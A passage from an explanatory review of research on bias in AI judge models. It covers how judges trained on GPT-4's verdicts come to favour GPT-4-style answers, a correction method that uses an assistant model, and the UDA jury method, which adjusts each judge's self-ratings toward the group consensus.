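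The copy trained by GPT-4 chose the better answer 18 percent of the time, against 27 percent for the copy trained by GPT-3.5. Both did worse than random guessing, so the flawed answers were evidently persuasive in themselves. The copy trained by GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a developer who checked only its overall accuracy would have missed the bias.

The difference shrank but remained when Liu and colleagues used only training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed. The judge must therefore have learned some of the preference from GPT-4's written explanations, where it praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations. So a jury of small judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts could share that preference, even if they had different base models.

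To correct the bias, the team used a second model, either GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model, as an assistant. They first trained a scoring model on the pairs where GPT-4 and the assistant agreed, and used it to discard pairs without a clear winner. The assistant then looked for serious flaws in both answers and rewrote GPT-4's explanations to account for them. A judge trained on the result favored GPT-4's text less and stayed accurate on six benchmarks. The researchers did not use the corrected judge to train a policy.

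*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a jury and also corrects its members. Ten models judged one another's answers, and a small neural network learned to adjust each judge's ratings toward the group's consensus. One of the network's inputs was how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. Before the correction, judges rated themselves from 21 percent below to 56 percent above the average rating the others gave them. Afterwards the range was 15 percent below to 4 percent above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

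The consensus can be wrong, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, for example, their method may reinforce that preference in the other judges. They tested the method on rankings of finished models, so its effect on the style of a model trained with it is unknown.
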